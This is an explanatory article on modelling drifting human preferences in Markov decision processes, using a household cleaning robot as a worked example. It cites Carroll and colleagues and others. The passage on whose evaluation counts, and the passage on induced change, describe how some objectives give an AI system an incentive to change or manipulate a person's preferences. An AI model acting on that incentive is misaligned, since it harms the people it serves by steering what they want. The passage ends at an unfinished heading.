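# Unpredictable preference drift in sequential decision models and adaptive agents

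## Sequential decisions and what it means for a preference to drift

A sequential decision model describes an agent, such as a robot, a piece of software or a person, that acts repeatedly, where each action affects both the immediate payoff and later choices. Engineers use these models to control machines and train recommender systems, and economists use them to describe saving and consumption. The agent usually has one fixed objective, but the preferences of the people it serves can change. Someone may want one thing from an assistant in January and another in June, and often nobody could have predicted the change in January. Preference drift is a change of this kind. The main question is whether a modeller can treat a changing preference as a state variable, i.e. as one more piece of information that the agent tracks from step to step, like a battery level. The answer depends on what changes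 when a preference drifts and how much anyone can know about the change beforehand.

### The Markov decision process

The standard sequential decision model is the Markov decision process (MDP). Its state s describes the situation at a given step, and its actions a are what the agent can do in that state. A transition function T(s′ | s, a) gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. A reward function R(s, a, s′) gives a number for how good that step was. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 reduces the weight of later rewards, so a reward k steps away counts γᵏ times as much as the same reward now.

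*Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, describes the Markov condition as the requirement that the distribution of future states depend solely on the current state. History can still matter, but the modeller has to include in the state anything from the past that affects the future. If a robot's battery runs down with use, for example, its charge belongs in the state. By the same reasoning, a preference that changes and affects rewards seems to be a candidate too.

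A policy π is a rule that gives an action for every state, a = π(s). The value function of a policy is the discounted total of rewards that the agent can expect from a state onwards if it follows that policy:

Vπ(s) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | s₀ = s, actions from π ]

Under the best policy, values satisfy the Bellman equation:

V(s) = maxₐ Σₛ′ T(s′ | s, a) · [ R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) ]

The value of a state is the reward from the best action there plus the discounted value of the next state, averaged over the states that action could lead to. An agent that has V only needs to look one step ahead, because V(s′) already includes the later consequences.

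Planning computes a policy from a model of T and R before the agent acts, classically with Richard Bellman's dynamic programming. Reinforcement learning improves a policy by trial and error, using the rewards the agent receives. Both take the reward function as given. The same R is used to compute V(s′) and the values of later states, so the agent evaluates its future actions by its current objective. By convention, the calculation of reward is also outside the agent's control, because it defines the task. Neither assumption is safe when the reward represents what a person wants, since those wants may change over time and the agent may influence them.

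### A robot with two modes

For example, a household robot might clean in a fast mode or a quiet mode. Its owner currently wants either speed or quiet. Each morning the robot picks a mode for the day. A day in the mode the owner wants gives a reward of 1, and a day in the other mode gives 0. Changing mode subtracts c from the reward, say because the robot has to refit its brushes.

Suppose first that the owner wants quiet and always will. The state is then the mode the robot was in yesterday. With γ = 0.9, a robot already in quiet mode stays there and has a value of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. A robot in fast mode gets 1 − c + 0.9 × 10 = 10 − c if it changes this morning and 0 if it never changes, so it should change at once whenever c is below 10. With c = 2, its value is 8.

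Now suppose the owner will want quiet for only n days and speed for good after that, and the robot knows this. Switching to quiet mode carries a penalty of 2 today, and switching back carries another 2 after n days. Compared with staying in fast mode throughout, the gain is (1 − 0.9ⁿ)/0.1 − 2 − 2 × 0.9ⁿ, which simplifies to 8 − 12 × 0.9ⁿ. This is negative for three days or fewer and positive from four days on. The robot should therefore stay in fast mode if the wish will last three days and switch if it will last a month, so knowing only the owner's present preference is not enough to act well on it.

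### What counts as drift

Let the preference parameter θ label the reward function that expresses what the owner wants at a given time. Preference drift is change in θ over time. If θ changes to θ′, then Rθ(s, a, s′) and Rθ′(s, a, s′) differ for at least one transition, so the same action, in the same situation and with the same result, is now evaluated differently. The notation comes from *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024), which examines what happens to AI systems when the preferences they serve can change.

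The word "same" matters most here. If the owner starts asking for quiet mode after a year of fast mode, the change could have several causes that are not drift in this sense.

She may have learned from a neighbour that quiet mode does not leave dust behind, as she had assumed. In that case she wanted a clean floor all along, and only her belief about how to get one has changed. Or the cause may be satiation, if she has had enough noise for today but would be happy with fast mode tomorrow. Carroll and colleagues give the example of someone who does not want breakfast right after eating it, and they doubt that this should count as a change of reward function.

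Her circumstances may have changed instead. Perhaps she now takes calls from home, and she would always have wanted quiet during a call. Then the function is unchanged and only the state is new. Research on learning from data streams makes a similar distinction. *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (Cossu, Giannini and colleagues, 2026) uses "concept drift" for changes in the process behind the data that force a learned model to change. Real drift changes the correct answer for familiar inputs, while virtual drift introduces new kinds of input and leaves the old answers correct. The owner's calls from home are a virtual drift for the robot, which had never seen her on a call and so had no occasion to learn that she wants quiet during one.

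The remaining possibility is that she tried quiet mode for the first time and discovered that it suited her. *Preference Discovery* (Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig, 2017) builds an economic model of this process, in which a consumer has fixed true tastes and separate estimates of them. The consumer buys whatever looks best by her estimates, and corrects an estimate only after consuming the good often enough to learn her taste for it. Her choices look unstable while she is learning, although her tastes never change. She never buys a good that she wrongly expects to dislike at the start, so that mistake can last a lifetime.

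These distinctions matter because the right response differs. Information can correct a mistaken belief, a trial run can show the owner whether she likes an untried mode, and satiation passes on its own. None of this helps much if what the owner knows and how she lives haven't changed, but she has come to care more about calm than about having the floor done by noon.

That last case is close to what Strohmaier and Messerli, in *Preference Change* (2023), call fundamental preference change. They treat preferences as mental states that cause choices, and divide them into derived and fundamental ones. Wanting the lottery ticket in someone's left hand is a derived preference if it rests on wanting to win and believing that this ticket wins. A fundamental preference does not rest on any further preference. Fundamental preference change occurs if and only if at least one fundamental preference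 changes, is gained or is lost. Strohmaier and Messerli argue that such preferences exist because a finite mind cannot hold an endless chain of justifying preferences, and a chain that loops back on itself would not justify anything. People also stop giving reasons at some point. Someone who prefers the smell of old books to perfume may be able to say what caused the preference, but that cause is not a further preference on which it rests.

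If preferences are mental states, a change in behaviour is only evidence of drift. Measures used in practice are often looser. *MEMOIR* (2026), which studies recommender systems that keep a memory of past behaviour, measures drift partly by how much the mix of product categories a user engages with shifts between adjacent periods. In Amazon reviews of electronics and of clothing and jewellery, the shift is large, and the typical user engages only with new items in every period. But a person who reviews a laptop in spring and boots in autumn probably needed different things at different times, without any change in taste. The measure captures something a recommender has to handle, but it probably greatly overestimates how often tastes change.

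A learning system can apply the strict definition only imperfectly. Carroll and colleagues informally treat a reward function as whatever a state-of-the-art reward-learning method would recover from a person at a given moment. Existing methods do not separate beliefs, moods and cravings from preferences, so they all end up in the learned θ. Carroll and colleagues agree that a change of belief should generally not count as a change of reward function, but consider full separation very hard. A learned θ will therefore seem to drift more often than the person's fundamental preferences do.

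### The case for stable tastes

Some economists would go further and attribute nearly all apparent changes of taste to other causes. Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, proposed to treat tastes as stable over time and similar between people, and to explain changes in behaviour by changes in prices and incomes. In their model, households value the "commodities" they produce from purchased goods with their own time and skill, rather than the goods themselves. Each commodity has a hidden price, which is what it costs the household to produce.

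Music is their leading example. Alfred Marshall had observed that the more good music a man hears, the stronger his taste for it is likely to become. In Stigler and Becker's model, the listener produces music appreciation from listening time and a stock of skill built up by earlier listening. As the stock grows, an hour yields more appreciation, so the shadow price of appreciation falls and the listener consumes more of it, even though the utility function stays the same. Heroin has the opposite effect, because past use lowers the user's capacity to produce euphoria. Each dose yields less, and a user whose demand for euphoria hardly responds to its price takes more heroin while getting less euphoria. In the case of fashion, people have a stable preference for social distinction, which last year's coat no longer provides.

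They call this an assertion about the world, which they do not claim to have proved, and say it should be judged by whether it yields more useful results than the alternative. They also complain that unstable tastes have served as a "convenient crutch" when an analysis gets stuck. The complaint is fair, because a modeller who may change the utility function at will can fit any behaviour. Their approach also has testable implications, e.g. that a tax would reduce addicts' use of a harmfully addictive good relatively little, and that older people should respond less to a permanent change in their surroundings because they have fewer years left to benefit from new skills.

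Strohmaier and Messerli accept the warning but reject the conclusion. Heroin acts on the nervous system, and preferences are states of that system, so the drug could change what a person fundamentally wants by a known causal route. Growing up could do the same. They add that the stable-taste account of addiction needs an unobserved commodity and a special assumption about demand for it, which is not obviously less ad hoc than a change of taste. They seem to be right about heroin, at least, but Stigler and Becker have the stronger argument about fashion.

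The listener's stock of skill carries over from one day to the next, depends on past actions and alters what an hour of music is worth, so for a planner it is a state variable. Stigler and Becker thus move the changing quantity out of the reward function and into the state. Accounts with stable and drifting tastes might predict next week's listening equally well, but they differ in how they evaluate it. If tastes are stable, one utility function applies to the listener's whole life, whereas if they drift, the younger and the older listener may disagree about whether the hours were well spent.

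### Two hard cases

Growing skill, discovery (he liked this music all along and is finding out) and drift can each explain why Marshall's music lover listens more over time. A record of his listening hours would not show which explanation is right, but his later behavior might. In the basic model of Delaney and colleagues, a taste stays learned once it is learned, so a listener who loved string quartets for ten years and then permanently lost interest would count against discovery. Stigler and Becker could allow for a decline in old age, when maintaining the skill is no longer worthwhile. If he gave them up at forty, with his hearing, free time and income unchanged, drift would be the more natural description, though an economist could probably still attribute the change to a rise in some hidden price.

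The other case comes from Strohmaier and Messerli. An outgoing person learns from a letter that someone they loved has died, and no longer wants to go to parties. As with the lottery ticket, new information set off the change. But the letter contained nothing about parties, and the person has no deeper preference that, combined with the news, makes staying at home a better means to an end. This is therefore a fundamental preference change caused by information, and a system that treats every change prompted by news as a change in belief would misclassify it.

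Grief is still difficult to classify. In the first weeks, the withdrawal may be a passing emotional state, like satiation but slower to fade. If the person still avoids company five years later, hardly anyone would describe it that way. There is no sharp line between the two, and on the day the letter arrives nobody can tell which it will be. If the robot's bereaved owner asks for quiet, then with the numbers above the robot only needs to determine whether the wish will last at least four days.

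### Where the change comes from and how fast it goes

Exogenous change would happen whatever the agent does. For example, the robot's owner grows less impatient with age. Induced change results from the agent's actions, as when a year of the robot's racket leaves her unable to bear noise. Change is induced when the preference dynamics, the probabilities of moving from one θ to another, depend on the action a.

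Economists have long disputed how much preference change is induced. John Kenneth Galbraith held that the central function of advertising is to create new desires. Stigler and Becker replied that advertising changes consumers' beliefs, correct or not, about how much a product will do for them, but doesn't change their tastes. Carroll and colleagues take seriously the possibility of influence by AI systems, which interact with the same person repeatedly. Induced and exogenous change can also be hard to tell apart in practice. If a robot has only ever used fast mode, its data can't show whether its owner would have come to hate noise anyway. The difference matters because the robot can at most forecast exogenous change. If its actions induce the change, choosing an action partly means choosing what the owner will want, so the robot has an incentive problem as well as a prediction problem.

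Cossu and colleagues distinguish three speeds of drift: abrupt, gradual, in which the old and new patterns overlap, and incremental, which passes through intermediate stages. An old pattern can also return, which is called recurring drift. The drift is abrupt if the owner wants quiet from Monday because she has started a meditation practice, and gradual if she wants it one day in ten, then one in three, then nearly always.

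There is little evidence about which pattern is typical. *PEARL* (2026), on a learning method for users whose preferences change, describes real drift as typically gradual, with a period of rapid change and then settling, and excludes endless drift as unrealistic. In its simulation, the preferences of 75% of users shift over the first three rounds of training and then stay fixed for the other seven. This is an assumption about people, not a finding. *MEMOIR* hypothesizes that users with moderate drift swing back and forth. *HorizonBench* (2026), a test of how well AI assistants keep up with users over long periods, ties every change to a life event, citing psychological work on how preferences shift with experience and roles. An event can imply a new preference before the user states it, so a change that looks abrupt from the requests alone may have come with some warning.

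A sudden change in preference is also hard to tell from noise at first. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026), which uses long records of real users' activity to test personalised assistants, treats an isolated contradiction as noise and a repeated pattern as a possible shift in what the user wants. This is sensible, but a robot that waits for a third request before adapting will spend days in the wrong mode when the change is genuine. Repetition also doesn't distinguish drift from changed circumstances, since an owner who now works from home will ask for quiet every weekday even if their preferences haven't changed.

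### Three degrees of unpredictability

"Unpredictable" can mean quite different things, and the answer to the state-variable question differs with them.

In the mildest case, the planner knows which preferences are possible and how they change over time. Suppose the owner wants either speed or quiet, and each morning there is a 10% chance that she has switched. The probability that she wants the same thing as today is 90% for tomorrow but only 50.5% for three weeks from now. Her preference changes at random, but each preference has a definite probability on every future day, which is all the Bellman equation requires. The planner can therefore add θ to the state and plan as usual, at least as long as it is clear whose evaluation the rewards should follow.

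Planning is harder when the planner knows the possible preferences but not how likely each is to give way to another. The robot knows that its owner may want speed or quiet, but not whether the daily chance of a switch is one in ten or one in a thousand. If that chance is fixed, the robot could estimate it by watching for long enough. But there may be no fixed chance if the switches depend on events in the owner's life that follow no stable pattern. Cossu and colleagues observe that concept drifts are usually unpredictable because the process that generates the data is hidden, and a person's reasons for changing are similarly hidden from a cleaning robot. The planner can still include θ in the state, but it has to guess the transition probabilities, and the resulting policy is optimal only relative to that guess. With c = 2, the robot will change modes if it expects the wish for quiet to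 last a month, but not if it expects three days.

In the worst case, the list is incomplete. A guest asks the owner where the robot's camera footage goes. She had never thought about it, but from then on she cares more about whether the robot records than about speed or quiet. The planner had assigned no probability to this preference because it wasn't on the list. *Revealed Deliberate Preference Change* (Boissonnet, Ghersengorin and Gleyze, 2020) models changes of this kind. Its decision maker compares options by a set of relevant attributes, and on becoming aware of an attribute can decide to count it or ignore it from then on. In one example, an employer becomes aware of discrimination in hiring and deliberately stops taking race into account. The paper separates such changes from belief updating, because hearing that something might or might not happen can change a decision without giving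 any information about whether it will happen. Two people with identical dispositions may end up choosing differently because they noticed the same attributes in a different order.

In the model, the analyst who observes the choices has a complete, finite list of attributes, but the person making the choices does not. A robot serving its owner usually lacks such a list too. It cannot make θ a full state variable because it cannot write down all the values θ might take. At best, it can leave room for something unnamed or revise its model once the new concern appears. It also cannot easily tell that it lacks a complete list, because years of data in which the owner asked only for speed or quiet would look the same whether or not a guest was about to mention the camera.

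## Writing the preference into the state

A planner cannot store a preference that nobody has listed. In the easier case, the robot's owner only ever wants speed or quiet, and she tells the robot each morning which it is. Whether her wish belongs in the state depends on what a state should contain, and textbooks are vague about this. The operations researcher Warren Powell collects several attempts at a definition on the web page *State variables*. One of them, from Martin Puterman's standard work on MDPs, reads, "At each decision epoch, the system occupies a state." That doesn't help a modeller decide whether to include the owner's wish.

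### What a state has to contain

Powell (2020), in *On State Variables, Bandit Problems and POMDPs*, proposes a practical definition of a state variable. (POMDPs are decision problems in which the agent cannot see the whole state.) A state variable is a function of history that, combined with new information from outside, is necessary and sufficient to compute the rewards, the constraints on actions and the transition function. If the modeller has already chosen a type of policy, the state must also contain whatever that policy uses. The state therefore holds everything relevant from the past and nothing else, so it usually leaves out what the owner wanted last March.

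Powell then claims that every properly modelled sequential decision problem is Markovian. This follows from the definition, because a state that contains everything the planner needs from now on makes the earlier history redundant. In Powell's example, a battery buys and sells electricity, and the next price depends on the current price and the two before it. On Powell's definition the state includes all three prices, but people often call only the current price the state, notice that it isn't enough, and describe the problem as history-dependent. The probabilist Erhan Çinlar, whom Powell quotes, holds instead that enlarging the state space can make any process Markovian. The two views hardly differ mathematically, but with Powell's definition a modeller knows to look for missing variables in the functions that the planner has to compute.

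The reward is one of those functions, so a new objective can require a new state. *State variables* gives an example, again from Puterman's book. A traveller crosses a network of roads and wants to minimise the second-highest cost on the route, rather than the total. Puterman concludes that Bellman's equation no longer works. Powell replies that the state must include the two highest costs so far as well as the traveller's location, because those costs determine whether the next road will change the second-highest cost.

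The same reasoning applies to preferences. *State-dependent Problems*, a chapter of Powell's textbook on reinforcement learning, covers problems in which the performance metric depends on information that changes over time, and puts that information in the state. The robot needs θ to compute today's reward, and θ changes, so θ belongs in the state. A fixed preference would go in the initial description of the problem, where Powell puts constants such as the size of the battery. This is why an ordinary MDP can leave θ out of the state.

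Including θ in the state may not be enough. Suppose the owner is more likely to change her mind back if she changed it only yesterday. The robot then needs the number of days since her last change to predict tomorrow's wish, so the state must include that number too. If each noisy day lowers her tolerance a little, the state must also include a count of noisy days.

### The augmented state

The augmented state is the pair (s, θ). Its transition function T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) gives the probability that action a leads to situation s′ and preference θ′. If the change in preference is exogenous and the rest of the world does not depend on it, this is a product of two familiar parts:

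T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) = T(s′ | s, a) · P(θ′ | θ)

If the agent's actions induce the change, the second factor becomes P(θ′ | θ, s, a). In both cases the Bellman equation keeps its form:

V(s, θ) = maxₐ Σₛ′,θ′ T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) · [ Rθ(s, a, s′) + γV(s′, θ′) ]

The planner evaluates today's step by today's preference θ. The term V(s′, θ′) covers the later steps, each evaluated by the preference held at that time.

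*HorizonBench* uses the same idea for AI assistants. A simulated user has a list of preferences, each with one of a finite set of values. The list stays constant until a life event changes some of its entries. Once the current list is known, the conversations so far add no information about how well a reply suits the user, so the list is a state variable in Powell's sense.

### When changing mode pays

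The robot has four augmented states, one for each combination of yesterday's mode (fast or quiet) and this morning's wish (speed or quiet). The wish persists from one morning to the next with probability p. The rewards are as before, except that changing mode reduces the reward by c.

The two modes are symmetrical, so the planner only needs to know whether yesterday's mode matches today's wish. Let A be the value of a morning when they match and B the value of a morning when they do not. On a matching morning the robot keeps its mode:

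A = 1 + γ[pA + (1 − p)B]

On a mismatched morning it takes the better of changing and staying:

B = max{ 1 − c + γ[pA + (1 − p)B], γ[pB + (1 − p)A] }

The value of changing is 1 − c + γ[pA + (1 − p)B], which equals A − c. The value of staying is γ[pB + (1 − p)A]. Subtracting one from the other shows that changing is better when

1 − c + γ(2p − 1)(A − B) > 0

If the robot does change on such mornings, then B = A − c, so A − B = c. Substituting this gives 1 > c[1 − γ(2p − 1)], and hence

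c < 1 / (1 − γ(2p − 1))

When c is above this threshold, the robot should never change mode. A − B then equals the threshold, so moving from a mismatch to a match would gain less than c.

A more intuitive argument gives the same result. If a mode matches the owner's wish today, the probability that it matches k days from now, minus the probability that it does not, is (2p − 1)ᵏ. Being in the right mode today is therefore worth γᵏ(2p − 1)ᵏ on day k, and summing over all days gives 1/(1 − γ(2p − 1)).

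With γ = 0.9 the thresholds are:

| Probability p that the wish persists | Average length of a wish | Highest cost worth paying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | permanent | 10 |
| 0.9 | 10 days | 3.57 |
| 0.7 | 3.3 days | 1.56 |
| 0.5 | 2 days | 1 |

At p = 0.5, today's wish carries no information about tomorrow's, so changing mode gains only today's reward of 1. With a penalty of 2 for changing mode, the robot should change if p is above about 0.78, which means wishes last longer than 4.5 days on average. This is close to the earlier result for a wish of known length, where changing mode was worthwhile if the wish lasted at least four days.

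So the planner can handle a random preference without difficulty. With p = 0.9 and c = 2, the best policy follows every change of wish, and a matching morning is worth 8.2. It would be worth 10 if her wish were permanent, but the robot has to refit its brushes whenever she changes her mind.

A wrong p can make the robot choose the wrong plan. If the true probability is 0.7 but the robot believes it is 0.9, it changes mode after every change of wish, and a mismatched morning is worth 2.6 instead of the 4.2 it would be worth if the robot left its mode alone. With the opposite error, the robot never changes mode, and a mismatched morning is worth 3.2 instead of 6.2. An error is harmless if the robot believes 0.8 and the truth is 0.95, because both numbers are above 0.78, the point where the best plan changes. The robot needs an accurate p only when p is close to that point.

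### Dynamic Reward MDPs

Augmenting the state with the preference assumes that each step has one reward, determined by the preference held at that step. Carroll and colleagues drop this assumption in their Dynamic Reward MDP (DR-MDP), which consists of a set of states S, a set of preference parameters Θ, a set of actions A, a transition function T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), and a family of reward functions Rθ(s, a, s′), one for each θ in Θ.

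The DR-MDP has the same states, actions and transitions as the augmented MDP, but the reward function for each θ applies to every transition, including those that happen while the person holds another preference. If the owner wants speed on Tuesday and the robot cleans in fast mode, the DR-MDP records both a reward of 1 for Tuesday under the preference for speed and a reward of 0 under the preference for quiet.

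A DR-MDP therefore becomes an optimisation problem only once someone chooses an objective U(ξ), which assigns a single number to a whole trajectory ξ, the complete sequence of states, preferences and actions. U could evaluate each day by the owner's preference on that day and add up the resulting rewards. Carroll and colleagues call this the real-time reward, and it is what the robot has been maximising so far, apart from the discounting. U could also evaluate every day by the owner's first preference, or by her last one. Carroll and colleagues compare eight such objectives.

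### Any objective can become an ordinary MDP

Once someone has chosen U, the problem becomes a standard one. Carroll and colleagues give a short, constructive proof that for any objective U(ξ) in a DR-MDP, there is an ordinary MDP with the same optimal policies.

The new MDP's state at step t is the full history (s₀, θ₀, a₀, …, sₜ, θₜ). When the agent acts, the transition function draws the next situation and preference with the same probabilities as before and appends them to the history, along with the action. The reward is zero at every step except the last, where it equals U(ξ) for the completed history. The agent can identify the last step by counting the entries in the history.

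Under any policy, a given trajectory has the same probability and the same total, U(ξ), in both problems. Every policy therefore has the same expected score in both, so the same policies are best in both. Like Powell's battery, the new MDP is Markovian because its state contains everything the reward could depend on.

The theorem shows that standard decision models can represent changing preferences. With a large enough state, a fixed reward function can represent an objective that depends on the order in which preferences came, how often they changed, or what the person thinks of it all at the end. But the construction takes U as given, so it doesn't help in choosing U. It also copies the transition function from the DR-MDP, so someone still has to supply the probabilities with which preferences change.

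### The price of storing the history

A stored history grows every day. If the robot records one wish and one mode a day, with four possible combinations, there are 4⁷ = 16,384 possible records after a week and about 10¹⁸ after a month. In general, storing a history of length H can expand the state space to the order of (|S| + |A|)ᴴ, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions (Pitis, 2023, *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*).

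Using the full record as the state harms learning even more than storage. Hutter (2014), in *Extreme State Aggregation Beyond MDPs*, points out that no history ever repeats. A robot that uses (s, θ) can average what happened after each choice across many mismatched mornings, but one that uses the full record meets each state at most once. The Bellman equation also becomes less useful. With ordinary states, the same values appear on both sides, so an algorithm can start from a guess and improve it until the two sides agree. With histories, the right-hand side always refers to a longer history than the left, and Hutter notes that this rules out any learning method that relies on counting visits to a state.

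Usually the planner needs much less than the full history. Carroll and colleagues note that the pair (s, θ) is enough for the real-time reward. If each day is judged by the owner's first preference, the robot has to remember that preference as well. Suppose instead that she judges the whole week on Sunday evening, by whatever she wants then. Nobody can know on Wednesday what that day's cleaning was worth, but the robot only has to remember how many days it has spent in each mode. This count replaces the full history, as the traveller's two highest costs do. After seven days, the count of fast days, the current mode and the current wish have at most 8 × 2 × 2 = 32 combinations, compared with 16,384 possible full records.

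Pitis finds a similar shortcut for an agent with several objectives that discount the future at different rates. In one example, a day of play is worth 0.5 and a day of work 0.3, with discount factors of 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. Working forever has a total value of 3.00, playing once and then working forever has 3.20, and playing twice first has 3.18, so the best plan is to play exactly once. An agent that cannot remember whether it has already played faces the same choice each day, plays every time, and gets a total of 1.00, the worst result of the four.

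To follow the best plan, the agent has to change the weights of the two objectives as it goes. After the first day, the weight of play falls to 0.5 and that of work to 0.9. Working from the second day on is then worth 0.9 × 3.00 = 2.70, while playing once more is worth 2.68, so the agent starts working. The state needs one extra number per objective, but no record of past days. Pitis points out that how to set the discount factor of the combined objective remains an open question of value.

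Hutter studies when such compression works. A map φ assigns each history to one of a small number of states. If all histories assigned to the same state give the same probabilities for the next state and reward, the small model is an MDP, and its optimal policy is also optimal for the original problem. Reducing the robot's past to "match" or "mismatch" is a map of this kind. Hutter's main result is that even when the small model fails this test, the solution of an associated small MDP can come close to solving the original problem, provided that the true solution is roughly the same for all histories assigned to the same state. This is encouraging for modelling preferences, because the compressed state does not have to predict everything about the person. But the modeller needs some reason to believe that people whose histories are assigned to the same state need the same treatment.

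### Whose evaluation counts at each step

Preference drift might be handled without a special model by putting θ in the state, writing a single reward function that depends on it, and solving the resulting MDP. Carroll and colleagues argue that this proposal can mean two different things.

A transition in the augmented MDP runs from (s, θ) to (s′, θ′), so it contains two preferences, and they may disagree. If the owner wants quiet on Monday morning and speed on Tuesday morning, either preference could be used to evaluate Monday's cleaning. The real-time reward objective evaluates each step by the preference held at that step, but the notation does not justify choosing θ over θ′. Carroll and colleagues also consider the real-time reward a poor choice in many settings, because it can give an agent a reason to change the person's preferences.

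Alternatively, the augmented MDP does not specify which preference evaluates which step. It is then no more informative than a DR-MDP without an objective, and it is harder to work with because it has no notation for how a person with preference θ judges a step taken under θ′. Such judgements can matter a great deal. Carroll and colleagues mention someone who is not being manipulated now and considers a future in which they are manipulated and happy about it. Their present judgement of that future seems relevant, but a reward function that only records how they feel at each moment would leave it out.

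The robot example shows how large the difference can be. Suppose the owner wants quiet this morning and, whenever she wants quiet, considers every fast day worthless, including days when she will ask for speed. Let the robot start in quiet mode, with p = 0.9, c = 2 and γ = 0.9. The table gives the values of two policies.

| Policy | Each day judged by that day's wish | Every day judged by this morning's wish |
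|---|---|---|
| Follow each change of wish | 8.2 | 5.0 |
| Stay in quiet mode | 6.8 | 10 |

Both columns have the same states, actions and probabilities, and the robot knows θ every morning, but the best policy depends on the column. Most people would probably choose the first column for a cleaning robot without much thought. The choice is harder if the owner's wish is to stay sober and on Friday the owner asks the robot to fetch the wine.

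The theorem proves that the reward function of an augmented MDP can depend on θ and θ′ in any way the modeller likes, and that adding the history to the state allows any objective. A defender of the augmented MDP could cite this flexibility, but it supports the objection, because the modeller now has to decide which of these functions to use. Carroll and colleagues add that the mathematics may not contain enough information for this decision. They describe two situations with identical states, transitions and rewards in which intuition favours opposite answers.

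More detailed models raise the same question. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) model the state of the world, the person's preferences and the person's beliefs with one joint transition function, which depends on the AI system's actions and on how designers have set up the interaction. Separating beliefs from preferences improves on a θ that mixes them. The preference variable also has several layers, from momentary wants to lasting values. Kanwal and Tran conclude that, even with preference change in the model, alignment stays underdetermined until someone decides which preferences should count.

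One proposal limits how an AI system may change a person with two constraints. The first caps the total conflict between the person's layers of preference over time, and the second caps how much the person, looking back from the end, would object to what happened. Both apply to whole trajectories, so the state must include some memory of what has happened so far. A running total is enough for the conflict, but the retrospective judgement may require much more memory because it depends on preferences the person does not have yet.

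### From a representation to a usable model

If the modeller can list the possible preferences and say how they change, there is therefore always a state that makes the problem Markovian, though in the worst case it is the whole history. The existence of such a state does not guarantee that anyone can compute a policy on it, estimate its transition probabilities or defend its assumptions.

Computation becomes difficult when the state includes many preferences. The human study behind *HorizonBench* tracked 52 everyday preferences on a seven-point scale. A table with one row for each combination would need 7⁵², or almost 10⁴⁴, rows. Powell describes similar growth in a model of flu vaccination. The planner's state starts with two numbers describing its belief about how common flu is. Adding vaccine stocks, temperature and humidity brings the total to five, and a version with many regions can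 need thousands. Powell regards this as a serious problem only for methods that store a separate value for every state, since other methods can approximate. A cleaning robot can also ignore most of the 52 preferences, because they do not affect its rewards.

Estimation is harder to simplify. Carroll and colleagues sketch a way to learn Θ and its dynamics from data. A researcher would gather a large and diverse group of people, sort them by their current θ, learn a reward function for each group, and estimate the transition probabilities from records of how people moved between groups. This works only if different people can share the same θ, their preferences change according to the same probabilities, the data cover all the relevant transitions, and the researcher can observe θ. Kanwal and Tran point out that in practice preferences and beliefs are hidden, and a system has to infer them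 from behaviour, feedback and language.

Estimating even one transition probability takes a lot of work. For *HorizonBench*, 160 people filled in seven surveys over 13 weeks. Before an experience they had planned, they rated six preferences that it might affect, and they rated them again at the next survey, about two weeks later. The researchers counted an event as changing preferences if two to five of the six ratings moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. By this measure, 17.5% of 470 events changed preferences (95% confidence interval 13.2% to 21.9%). The figure depends on the cut-off. It is also an average, and an assistant that serves one person needs that person's rate, which may be as low as one event in twenty or as high as one in three.

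The robot could estimate its owner's p by watching her, but with p near 0.78, its estimate would still have a standard error of about 0.08 after thirty mornings. It could not reliably tell 0.7 from 0.85, and with a cost of 2, those two values require opposite plans.

*HorizonBench* also gives evidence that inferring the current preference is harder than acting on it. Its questions have five possible answers, and the best of the 25 models tested, Claude Opus 4.5, chose the reply that fitted the user's current preference 52.8% of the time. Adding one sentence that stated the change raised the accuracy of two of the newest models by 11 to 22 percentage points. These models evidently could use the value of θ when they had it, but had failed to infer it from the conversations.

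At some point the modeller also has to stop adding variables to the state and treat the remaining influences as chance. In another version of Powell's battery problem, the planner uses a forecast of the wind power available in the next period, so that forecast goes into the state. To predict how the forecast will change, the planner needs the forecast for two periods ahead, and so on up to the planning horizon. A preference can set off a similar chain. Predicting the owner's wish for quiet may require her work schedule, which may depend on her health or her employer's finances.

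Powell accepts the consequence. He also claims that every model of a real problem may be non-Markovian, which at first seems to contradict his first claim. In the flu example, the true spread of the disease depends on the weather and on infections 24 periods earlier, while the planner's model uses only the last three observations and the number of vaccinations. The planner's model is Markovian because the planner assumes that these are enough. Powell concludes that words like "Markovian" and "optimal" make sense only relative to a model.

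The same can happen with the robot. If the owner alternates weekly between day and night shifts, her wish may change every Monday. A robot that only counts changes will see one every seven mornings and estimate p at 6/7, or about 0.86. Under that estimate, changing mode is worthwhile only if it costs no more than 2.8. If it costs 3, the robot will never change mode. From a Monday when the robot is in the wrong mode, this policy is worth 3.24, while changing mode every Monday would be worth 4.25. The robot has θ in its state, its estimate of how often θ changes is correct, and its policy is optimal for its model, but its state doesn't include the day of the week or which shift she is on.

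## Inferring a hidden preference as it moves

So far, the owner has told the robot every morning what she wants, but few people would keep that up for long. A robot in an ordinary household has to estimate θ from hints, such as a complaint about the noise, while θ may be changing. The preference still belongs in the state, but the robot cannot observe its value directly.

### Planning with a belief

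In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the agent receives an observation o after each action instead of seeing the state. The probability of that observation, O(o | s′, a), depends on the new state s′ and the action a. Transitions, rewards and discounting work as in an ordinary MDP.

The agent can keep a belief state b, a probability distribution over the states it might be in. It updates b in two steps. First it predicts, by applying the transition function to its old belief. Then it corrects the prediction with Bayes' rule, giving more weight to states that made the observation likely:

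b′(s′) = O(o | s′, a) · Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s) / Pr(o | b, a)

The denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1.

The belief contains everything from the past that the agent needs, so a POMDP is also an ordinary MDP whose states are beliefs. Bui and Huynh (2026) prove this in *BECON* for an agent whose hidden state includes a drifting preference. If the next preference depends only on the current one, some optimal policy uses the past only through the belief. However, the belief MDP is much larger than the original problem. Even with two possible preferences, the robot's belief can be any number between 0 and 1, so the belief MDP has infinitely many states.

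Actions can also be useful because they change what the agent knows. Asking the owner a question may be the best action even though it doesn't clean the floor.

### When a question is worth its cost

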